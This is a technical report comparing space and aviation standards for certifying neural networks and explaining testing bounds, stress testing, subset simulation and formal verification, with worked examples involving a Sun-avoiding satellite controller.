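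To explain what is missing, ECSS borrows seven challenges from a white paper by DEEL, a research project with members from the aviation, rail and car industries. One is resilience, the ability to keep operating after a fault. Engineers often achieve it by installing two different versions of a component, but this is harder with neural networks because two networks trained on the same images can easily make the same mistake. Another is specifiability. People often use machine learning because they cannot write down what they want, such as which patterns of pixels are a docking port, and without a complete requirement they have nothing exact to verify the software against.

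ECSS advises teams to ask first whether they need machine learning. NASA gives the same advice more firmly and would reserve machine learning for problems that are statistical by nature or whose rules nobody can code. For the example satellite, this advice leads to a mixed design. Engineers should code the 45-degree limit directly, since it takes only one line, and use a network, if at all, to choose where to point within that limit.

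#### Data checks and model tests

ECSS separates three sets of data. Developers use training data to set the model's weights, validation data to choose settings such as the number of layers, and test data to measure the result. The test data must be independent of the training data, and assigning images at random can easily break this independence. For example, a satellite may photograph one fire ten times in a minute. Random assignment then puts nearly identical pictures in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures memorization of the training images.

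Independent data can still be unrepresentative. A fire detector tested only on summer images could score very well and then fail on snowy ones. ECSS notes that the way to check for this depends strongly on the application, so a project has to define its operating domain and then look for gaps in the data.

For classifiers, the handbook offers a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real fires that the network finds:

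F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ECSS advises teams to aim for an F1 score above 0.9 and discard models below 0.8, though the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. For safety, that caveat is more important than the rule, because two networks with the same score can make different kinds of error. A network with perfect precision and a recall of 0.82 has an F1 score of 0.90, and it misses 18 fires in every 100. Another network, which a fire service would much prefer, could reach the same score by finding every fire and raising some false alarms.

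The model tests also cover robustness, which ECSS divides into local robustness, where similar inputs should get equivalent outputs, and global robustness, where the system should still do its job when inputs are abnormal or unknown. For the docking network, a local test might brighten an image slightly and check that the distance estimate hardly changes. A global test might put an unexpected object in front of the station. When a network controls a vehicle, its output affects the next input, so the handbook includes methods for studying the network and the vehicle together. Testers must also confirm that the flight version gives results consistent with the trained model, especially after engineers compress it to fit the flight computer.

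The handbook has one large gap in its coverage of reinforcement learning, which it defines but does not focus on. It concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a collection of data. Much of its advice on collecting and checking datasets therefore has no direct equivalent for the Sun-avoiding controller, which learned by trial and error in a simulator. The controller's developers would have to examine the simulator and the reward function instead.

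#### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways in which each part can fail, then work out the effects on the whole system and what would detect or limit them. European projects have long done this for ordinary equipment. ECSS extends it to learned software with a classification of machine learning failures and an example table. For the docking network, such a table might begin like this:

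| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate too long | Glare unlike anything in the training images | Late braking and possible collision | Rangefinder triggers a retreat |
| Distance estimate too short | Shadow that resembles part of the station | Early braking, wasted fuel and time | Limit on the length of the approach |
| No estimate in time | Overloaded processor | Guidance uses an old estimate | Timer stops the approach |
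| Estimate frozen at one value | Camera repeats the same image | Guidance does not notice the approach | Check that successive images differ |

Engineers can work out how each part of a valve might break, but a network has no such parts, and nobody could list every image that might confuse it. The table is still useful because the network outputs only a distance, which can be too long, too short, late, absent or stuck. Engineers can protect against each of these failures without knowing its cause. The table also shows that overestimates are much more dangerous than underestimates, so the team might train the network to lean towards short estimates.

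The analysis can't show how often each failure will happen. Engineers may have records from thousands of similar parts when they assess a valve, but for a new network they have only its own test results.

### The planned European standard

ECSS intends to issue a standard for machine-learning software as well as a handbook. Its October 2025 chart of engineering documents lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025).

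The ECSS machine learning standard is not yet in force. ECSS's *Active Standards*, which carries a notice from June 2026, does not include it, and ECSS's *News archive* shows no public review of a draft up to November 2025. Public review comes before publication and can be slow. The latest revision of the general software standard took two years and eight months from the start of its review to its release in April 2025, while a new standard on simulation took about nine months. Projects should therefore probably not count on having the machine learning standard before 2027.

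The April 2025 revision did not fill the gap. ECSS (2025) lists security and code verification among its main changes, but not machine learning.

ECSS is also restructuring its whole collection. The new edition, Issue D, will separate requirements from acceptable ways of meeting them and from explanations. ECSS originally planned to release it in early 2026 but now plans to do so at the end of 2026. ECSS (2025) put the update of its general software handbook on hold until the restructuring is complete.

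ESA has funded a project that tries out verification methods on three uses of machine learning: finding anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. ESA hopes that the results will extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard. Its *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* notes that machine learning teams train, evaluate and retrain in a loop, whereas the ECSS standards support a different pattern of development. The new standard will have to resolve this mismatch. The report recommends a single life cycle for both kinds of development, with separate quality measures for the data and the model.

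### What binds a project and what is advice

NPR 7150.2D is binding within NASA, with "shall" marking requirements and "should" marking recommendations. NASA can still grant relief from a requirement if a project submits its reasons and an evaluation of the risk. Where people's safety is at stake, those who would bear the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it. The rules bind contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, only as far as their contracts specify. A project cannot avoid the rules by buying a finished network, because it must verify a purchased component to the same level as one it develops.

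Topic 8.25 is part of a handbook, so it is advisory even where it uses the word "must". A project manager could ignore its recommendation on safety-critical uses without breaking a requirement, but would still have to meet SWE-219 or get a waiver. NASA therefore requires a coverage figure that reveals almost nothing about a network, and leaves the more relevant evidence optional.

The European standards bind a company when a customer writes them into a contract, after removing or changing requirements that do not suit the project. ECSS has no plans for a certification scheme. ECSS handbooks are supporting material. CEN/CLC's *Space engineering* (2021), the European standards bodies' edition of an ECSS verification handbook, states that the handbook contains no requirements, so no one can make it binding.

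The exclusion of category A therefore does not prevent a customer and a supplier from agreeing to put a network in a life-critical role with no backup. But they would have only the general software standards to work from, and ECSS has concluded that those are inadequate for verifying learned software in critical uses.

In practice, both NASA and European standards lead designers of dangerous functions to put conventional code around the neural network. NASA has a binding rule that no single software action may cause a hazard, so the network's output needs another check. In Europe, adding a qualified backup puts the network in a category that has guidance. The strictest requirements apply to the conventional code, and the network itself is handled mostly through advice and negotiation.

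## How civil aviation authorities approach machine learning

Aviation authorities have less room to negotiate than space agencies because passengers bear the risk. They also start from a software standard that manufacturers know well, DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. The European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a way to meet their rules.

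### Design assurance levels

Under DO-178C, the amount of work depends on how much harm the software could do. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes as identifying each function on board and the possible consequences of its loss or malfunction. The worst consequence determines the design assurance level (DAL).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code coverage |
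|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

At level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives. Engineers write high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and trace each one to the source code and back. They derive the tests from the requirements and use MC/DC to find what those tests missed. If the tests never ran some of the code, engineers must add a test, correct the requirements, remove the code or justify keeping it. They must also check any machine instructions that the compiler added and that match nothing in the source code.

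For large airliners, regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for long enough to measure that, so regulators rely on a strict development process instead of a measured failure rate.

### Where a trained model does not fit

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviewed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarises the problems the committee identified.

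Traceability fails between a neural network's high-level requirements and its low-level design. Suppose a network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway. The high-level requirement might be an error below one metre, and the low-level design is the list of weights. A reviewer can match every weight in the code to a weight in the design, but nobody can trace a weight back to the one-metre requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, identifies the same gap between the functional need and the low-level design.

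The requirements may also be incomplete, as ECSS warns. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, ask whether datasets should form part of the specification. For the runway network, the labelled images effectively define what a centre line is. If labellers marked the wrong painted line at some airports, the network would learn that mistake and still pass any test that used the same labels.

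Code coverage can't reveal such errors either. The small Sun-avoiding network needed two tests for full coverage because it ended in a decision to accept or reject. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can be enough. A network that outputs a distance makes no final decision, and one image will usually switch some nodes on and leave others off.

The committee was also concerned about connecting learned components to conventional systems, because developers describe a network's performance in probabilities. If the runway network processes ten images a second and gets 1 percent wrong, it makes 360 errors an hour. The software that receives its estimates has to tolerate those errors, and the safety assessment has to account for them. Unintended behaviour is also harder to predict and detect, and designers and pilots may be unable to tell why a network gave a particular answer.

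### Learning assurance

EASA's response to these problems is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and performs well on new data. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes vision systems for aircraft, in two projects between 2019 and 2021. The first used a landing guidance system as its example, and the second used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images.

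Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing at each level. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process, which adds a middle section for data and training.

#### Operating domain and data

The process begins with ordinary system requirements, from which engineers derive requirements for the learned component, including its operating domain. For the system that spots aircraft, the domain might specify distances, weather, the height of the Sun, the background terrain and the types of aircraft to detect. If engineers divide each of these five into four categories, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A collection of 100,000 images then has fewer than 100 per combination on average. It may have none of a small aircraft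 against snow with the Sun low, and engineers would miss that gap if they checked each condition separately.

Engineers then collect and label the data and divide it into training, validation and test sets. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects explicit requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, and a record linking each version of the model to the raw data and training run that produced it. An investigator can use this record to look into whether a failure came from bad data, although it doesn't make it possible to trace requirements to individual weights.

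#### Checks on the trained model

Before training, the team chooses its performance measures and the kinds of model it will try. After training, it selects one model and runs only that one on the test set. Cima and colleagues warn that teams must carefully control any testing of several models on the test set. If a team tests twenty models and keeps the best, part of that model's score is probably luck.

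The team also has to estimate how well the model will perform on data it has never seen. EASA asks for a numerical bound on that performance, which is much harder to provide than a test score. Safety engineers use the test failures to work out how each kind of mistake would affect the aircraft.

#### Checks on the version that flies

After training, developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's much smaller computer, and they may round the weights to save memory. Even tiny rounding errors could move a distant aircraft's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it. Engineers therefore measure the converted model's accuracy again, along with its running time and memory use. If they later change the onboard computer, they must decide which of these checks to repeat.

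The last step in the middle of the W is an independent check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data matched the requirements. Engineers then return to conventional testing of the whole system.

### The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324

The joint committee is turning these ideas into a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control. Its main unit is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Under the new standard, engineers set requirements for the constituent, manage its data, train it and verify it. They then build its software under DO-178C and its electronics under the equivalent hardware standard, both of which stay the same.

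A network may run partly on an ordinary processor and partly on a specialized chip. Each part could pass its own tests while the combination gives different answers from the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can therefore confirm that the network matches the trained model only after putting the parts together.

The first version of the standard covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and only up to DAL C. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The committee describes these limits as a way to contain the risk of a new technology. The limits are also practical, because a frozen model does not change after testing and supervised learning provides correct answers to test against. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such answers, because the benefit of an action may not appear until a minute later.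 The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second version. Its members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

The standard is years late. In 2021 Gabreau and colleagues expected the first version in 2022 and a second, on other kinds of AI, in 2024. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the document as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so it appears to be unpublished in early December 2026. EUROCAE doesn't expect the supporting information, the example uses or a study of reinforcement learning until mid-2027.

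### EASA's rulemaking

EASA is writing binding rules at the same time, partly because of the European Union's AI Act. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

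EASA sorts AI by the role of the human user. A level 1 system assists a person, and a level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight (EASA, 2026). A level 3 system can operate with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which provides guidance for early applicants. The proposed issue adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, so EASA's guidance already extends further than the first version of ARP6983 will.

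Until the rules are ready, EASA handles applications individually, using special conditions drawn from the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only supervised learning with frozen models, and nothing at DAL A or B. EASA also doesn't allow developers to lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system.

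### The FAA's roadmap and its first case

The FAA published Version I of its roadmap in 2024. It is a strategy document and sets no detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to use existing rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk uses and learn from real applications. When an applicant proposes something new, it and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

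Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose the function because it was only DAL D, and gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could satisfy the rules. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year and aimed to try out the approval process rather than to offer pilots a new capability.

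The case shows that a neural network can fit into existing procedures, but it was an easy case. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require code coverage or verification of low-level requirements, so the rules that networks have most trouble meeting hardly apply. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins could presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any number of test cases, but nobody has a comparable algorithm for recognising a runway in fog.

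### Two research reports from 2026

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the FAA published in June, covers research from September 2021 to September 2024. The researchers evaluated current verification and validation methods and newer assurance techniques for functions such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. They also assessed runtime assurance and contingency management (preparing the aircraft's response to a failure or an emergency) as ways to limit the damage from a bad output.

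They concluded that engineers need better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models, and that safety-critical uses require significant advances in assurance and certification. They recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. This is closer to EASA's approach than to the FAA's preference for existing rules. The research ended before the 2025 ballot on ARP6983, a standard that will meet part of the recommendation, at least up to DAL C.

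*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) describes a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. The report assumes the system is DAL A, the highest assurance level, in order to test its method on a hard case. The method requires the developer to argue that the product has three properties, rather than follow a list of development steps. The properties are intent, correctness and innocuity: the specification captures what people need, the product meets the specification in foreseeable conditions, and anything else the product does is harmless.

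Innocuity is probably the hardest property to show for a network, because no one can list everything the network does beyond its intended function. Paul and colleagues partly address this by setting requirements for the rest of the system, including the flight management system that receives the network's estimates. They consider the results promising but say the method needs more work. The report describes a hypothetical system and is not FAA policy, so it gives manufacturers no approved route to DAL A.

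### Where American and European specialists disagree

The two authorities agree on most of the technical problems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the main difference is that EASA writes general guidance before it approves products, while the FAA approves products first. Manufacturers learn earlier what they will need under EASA's approach, but some of its requirements may turn out to be impractical. The FAA's approach keeps the requirements close to real products, but an agreement about cruising altitudes gives little indication of what a landing system would need.

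They also differ over what counts as good evidence. The FAA is concerned that ARP6983 concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
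- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The FAA's position is reasonable, since a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor model. But direct measurements also depend on the process. An expected error of 1 percent is unreliable if the test images were too similar to the training images, and only records of how the team handled the data can rule that out. For functions above DAL D, authorities will probably need both kinds of evidence.

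American specialists also disagree about how much assurance has to change. Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins sees no need to reinvent it, because engineers can verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a network. But the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on the agency's machine-learning work, states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." The published evidence supports Ford only at the lower assurance levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have made conventional processes work up to DAL C for a few uses, such as classifying runway signs, but describes standard methods as insufficient above that level.

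EASA and the FAA also differ, to a lesser extent, on ethics. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) notes that EASA includes ethics, while the FAA leaves it out of its roadmap. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and wants responsibility to stay with the designers, which fits poorly with EASA's term "human-AI teaming".

Manufacturers mostly want the two authorities to accept the same evidence. Otherwise, a company may have to certify the same network twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues think the cost would probably keep machine learning out of many products.

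### What carries over to spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers can adopt much of learning assurance directly, especially for networks that interpret images. A docking camera needs a stated operating domain and traceable data as much as a landing camera does. The separate check on the converted model may matter more in space, where flight processors are often much weaker than the computers used for training. Some exchange between the two fields is already happening. The committee behind ARP6983 drew on the same DEEL white paper that ECSS used, and *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) covers both new kinds of air transport and space systems.

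A DAL reflects danger to an aircraft and the people on it, while the ECSS categories also cover the loss of a mission in which nobody would be hurt. A project therefore can't treat DAL C and ECSS category C as equivalent.

Aviation's early limits also exclude some of the uses that mission planners want most. The Sun-avoiding controller was trained by reinforcement learning, so the first version of ARP6983 would not cover it. A Mars lander has to act without human help, which makes it level 3 under EASA's classification, and the guidance for that level is still a proposal.

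Data may be the biggest obstacle. Evans reports that Iris Automation, which works on collision avoidance for aircraft, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software. Engineers building the first probe to visit a particular asteroid have no close-up images of it for training, so they have to use simulated images or pictures of other asteroids. They can't fully check how representative these are until the probe arrives.

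## How much testing and formal proof can show

Space agencies and aviation authorities both want to know how often a network will fail, but nobody can find out by testing every input. With 256 possible brightness levels for each pixel, there are 256¹⁰²⁴, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible greyscale images of just 32 by 32 pixels. A computer testing a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have finished fewer than 10²⁷. Most of these images are random speckle that no camera would ever record, but nobody knows how to list the rest.

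Engineers can test a sample of inputs and calculate what the results imply about the failure rate, or they can prove that the network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs. The mathematics is exact in both cases, but it depends on conditions that a learned component often doesn't meet.

### The bound from failure-free tests

Suppose a network has probability *p* of failing a randomly chosen test. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that probability to 5 percent:

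(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is then a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure probability, meaning that any network with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

Hobbs and colleagues ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests before their flight. Eight passes without a failure would support only the claim that the network's failure probability is below about 31 percent. A network that failed three times in ten would still pass eight tests in a row nearly 6 percent of the time.

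To show with 95% confidence that a network's failure probability is below one in a thousand, engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure. If the network fails once, they need about 4,740 tests in total. Showing that it meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years.

### The arguments of 1993

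In 1993, Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA about conventional software, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish reliability at that level.

They first dealt with a puzzle about what a failure rate means for software. A program doesn't wear out, and it gives either the right or the wrong answer to a given input. But the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the wrong answers appear at random times. If a program processes *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is:

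P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A flight control program might process ten inputs a second. To keep *P* at one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, *p* must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The average time to failure is then ten billion hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies of the program at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see the first one fail.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which the failure rate fell each time programmers removed a bug. If one program had kept improving at the same pace, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would have taken 340,000 years.

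Programs that make decisions less often need much less test time. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years, and at one decision a month it drops to 16 days. Butler and Finelli gave this case little weight because such programs usually take longer to run and flight controls never make decisions so rarely. But some spacecraft software makes only a few decisions a day, such as which target to photograph next.

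Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after watching a program work. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the program, they derived the probability that it will run for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without failure:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a 99 percent chance of lasting another 10 hours, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000. Establishing a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

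One failure in a billion hours may be a reasonable target, even if it sounds absurd. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Prior evidence and redundancy

Engineers usually have some opinion of a program before they test it, because they have reviewed the design and may have built similar products. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the program has a dangerous fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, and a 90 percent chance that it has no dangerous fault. After 2,995 clean tests, the probability of that fault falls to about 0.6 percent. If the suspected fault appears only once in a million uses, the same tests leave its probability at just under 10 percent.

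The result therefore depends mostly on the reviewers' 90 percent, and they need a good reason for that figure. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on every one of *n* earlier projects. Starting from ignorance, they put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92 percent after ten successes. Even that is optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

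Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. This view is reasonable for a one-line check of the angle to the Sun, but it helps much less with a network that reads images, because its developers already know it makes mistakes.

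Redundancy is another way to reduce testing. Suppose three programs do the same job and the system takes a majority vote. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then test each program just enough to establish its own failure rate and calculate the system's failure rate from those results.

Butler and Finelli objected that testing cannot show that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If a shared weakness makes them fail together once in ten million hours instead, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen. They would then assume a rate of joint failure 1,000 times too low.

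Experiments support the objection. In one that Butler and Finelli described, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

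Independence is easier to justify when the second program is simple enough that it may have no faults. If a network has a known failure probability of one in 1,000 and a simple check has a 1 percent chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on the same input is at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a check without faults never fails, however difficult the input. The check's specification must also be free of faults, and a broken sensor could still make both programs fail.

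Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which had not set a fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a project that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

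The limits are less severe for many robotic spacecraft than for airliners. Suppose the Sun-avoiding satellite makes ten manoeuvres a day for three years and its owners accept a 1 percent chance that it ever points too close to the Sun. That allows about one failure in 1.1 million manoeuvres, and demonstrating that rate would take about 3.3 million tests without a failure. At ten minutes each on real hardware, the tests would take 62 years. If a simulator can run a manoeuvre in one second, 100 processors could finish them in about nine hours.

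### Why the bound fails for learned components

Simulation makes it possible to run enough tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers are correct.

#### Simulated tests and real flight

The bound applies only to the conditions the tests represent. After 3.3 million clean simulated manoeuvres, engineers have good evidence about the network's failure rate in the simulator. If 1 percent of real manoeuvres involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a wheel that sticks briefly, and the network fails in half of those cases, the real failure rate is 0.5 percent. That is more than 5,000 times the bound, and another billion simulated tests would not reveal the difference.

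Hobbs and colleagues list unmodelled motion, sensor noise and actuator limits as typical causes of failure when a controller moves from simulation to reality. They also explain that reinforcement learning needs so many runs that the simulator has to be simple, but a simpler simulator leaves out more of the real spacecraft.

Simulator errors can hide faults in any controller, but the problem is worse for a learned one if engineers train and test it in the same simulator. Training rewards whatever works there, including behavior that depends on the simulator's errors. If simulated wheels respond instantly, the network may learn to turn at the last moment. It would then pass its tests, because the wheels respond instantly there too.

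Engineers can reduce the problem by testing in a different and more detailed simulator, and by varying uncertain quantities such as the satellite's mass and the delay in its wheels. Tests on real hardware are too slow to establish a very low failure rate, but they can show that the simulator is wrong. Engineers may therefore learn more from a few dozen hardware tests than from another million simulated ones.

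#### Tests that are not independent

The formula assumes independent tests, but data for learned components often come in clusters. A team with ten nearly identical satellite images of each of 300 fires has 3,000 images but only about 300 independent tests. If none of them fails, the result supports a failure probability below 1 percent, not 0.1 percent. Similarly, a controller that makes ten decisions a second does not pass 36,000 independent tests in an hour, because each situation follows from the one before.

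Choosing the best of several networks causes a similar error. If a team runs 2,995 new tests on each of 20 networks, and every network has a true failure probability of one in 1,000, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one network will pass all its tests by luck.

A team cannot add clean tests run before a change to those run after it, so it has to restart the count from zero after retraining. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long clean run afterwards can show that it did not.

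#### Inputs outside the test conditions

A sample that is representative at launch may not stay representative. Radiation may gradually add bright spots to a camera's images, or the target asteroid may turn out to be darker than expected. The bound does not apply to these out-of-distribution inputs.

Engineers can add such cases to the tests if they think of them, but they have to know how common the cases are. If bright spots affect 20 percent of images late in the mission but only 1 percent of test images, the tests will understate the late failure rate. For conditions nobody predicted, a project has to rely on monitors that work during the flight.

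### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover easy cases. If a failure occurs once in a million manoeuvres, engineers need about a million simulated runs to see it once, and they learn very little from the rest. They can find failures much faster by searching for them deliberately.

#### Adaptive stress testing

Hobbs and colleagues recommend searching for unusual cases in simple simulators, where each run takes little computation, and mention adaptive stress testing as an emerging method. Researchers developed this method in the 2010s to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It uses a learning program to search for conditions that make the system under test fail.

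For the example satellite, the second program would choose the sensor noise and delays at every step of a simulated manoeuvre. It would gain points when the sensor turns closer to the Sun and lose points for disturbances that are unlikely in real life. Without this penalty, it might switch off all the wheels instead of looking for a failure that could plausibly happen, such as one caused by four slightly wrong readings in a row.

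Engineers can replay such a failure, look for its cause and retrain the network. They can also calculate the probability of that sequence of disturbances under their noise model. But they can't get the overall failure rate from that probability, because many other sequences may also lead to failure. If the search finds nothing, they can't use the failure-free bound either, because the tests were not random. The search may also have missed a failure in a part of the input space it didn't explore.

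#### Subset simulation

Subset simulation does estimate a failure rate. It divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 random manoeuvres and record how close the sensor comes to the Sun in each. In the worst 100, it comes within 80 degrees. The engineers make small random changes to those 100 manoeuvres until they have 1,000 that all come within 80 degrees, using a sampling rule that keeps likely and unlikely cases in the right proportions. They take the worst 100 of these and repeat the process. If the limits are 80, 69, 60 and 52 degrees, and 200 of the final 1,000 manoeuvres break the 45-degree rule, the estimated failure probability is:

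0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

That is one in 50,000, from about 5,000 runs. Random testing would probably not have found a single failure in that many.

The method works best when near misses lead gradually to failures, and a network may not behave that way. The small faulty network in the section on agency standards correctly rejected commands between 15 and 45 degrees from the Sun but accepted those below 15 degrees. A search that started with harmless commands and moved towards the Sun could stop at the commands the network correctly rejected and never reach the fault. Errors in the simulator or in the assumed probabilities of noise and delay also carry over into the estimate, so a precise estimate can still be wrong for the actual flight.

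### Proving a property for every input in a region

In formal verification, engineers state a property, such as "the network rejects every command between 0 and 45 degrees from the Sun", and a program tries to prove it for all inputs in that range rather than testing a sample. The program either proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

The faulty network, which accepts a command if its score is above zero, is small enough to check by hand:

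a = max(0, angle − 40)

b = max(0, 20 − angle)

score = a + b − 5

To prove the property, a verifier has to show that the score is never above zero for any angle from 0 to 45.

The simplest method calculates a range for each layer in turn. If the angle is between 0 and 45, then angle − 40 is between −40 and 5, so *a* is between 0 and 5. Similarly, 20 − angle is between −25 and 20, so *b* is between 0 and 20. The score is therefore between −5 and 20. This doesn't prove the property, but the property may still hold because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones.

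The verifier can split the region and try again:

| Angle | a | b | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to 45° | 0 to 5 | 0 | −5 to 0 | Proved |
| 15° to 30° | 0 | 0 to 5 | −5 to 0 | Proved |
| 0° to 15° | 0 | 5 to 20 | 0 to 15 | Fails below 15° |

Three short calculations covered infinitely many angles and revealed a fault that tests with full code coverage had not. If engineers repair the network by multiplying *b* by zero, the score becomes *a* − 5. It then stays between −5 and 0 for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, and the proof takes one step.

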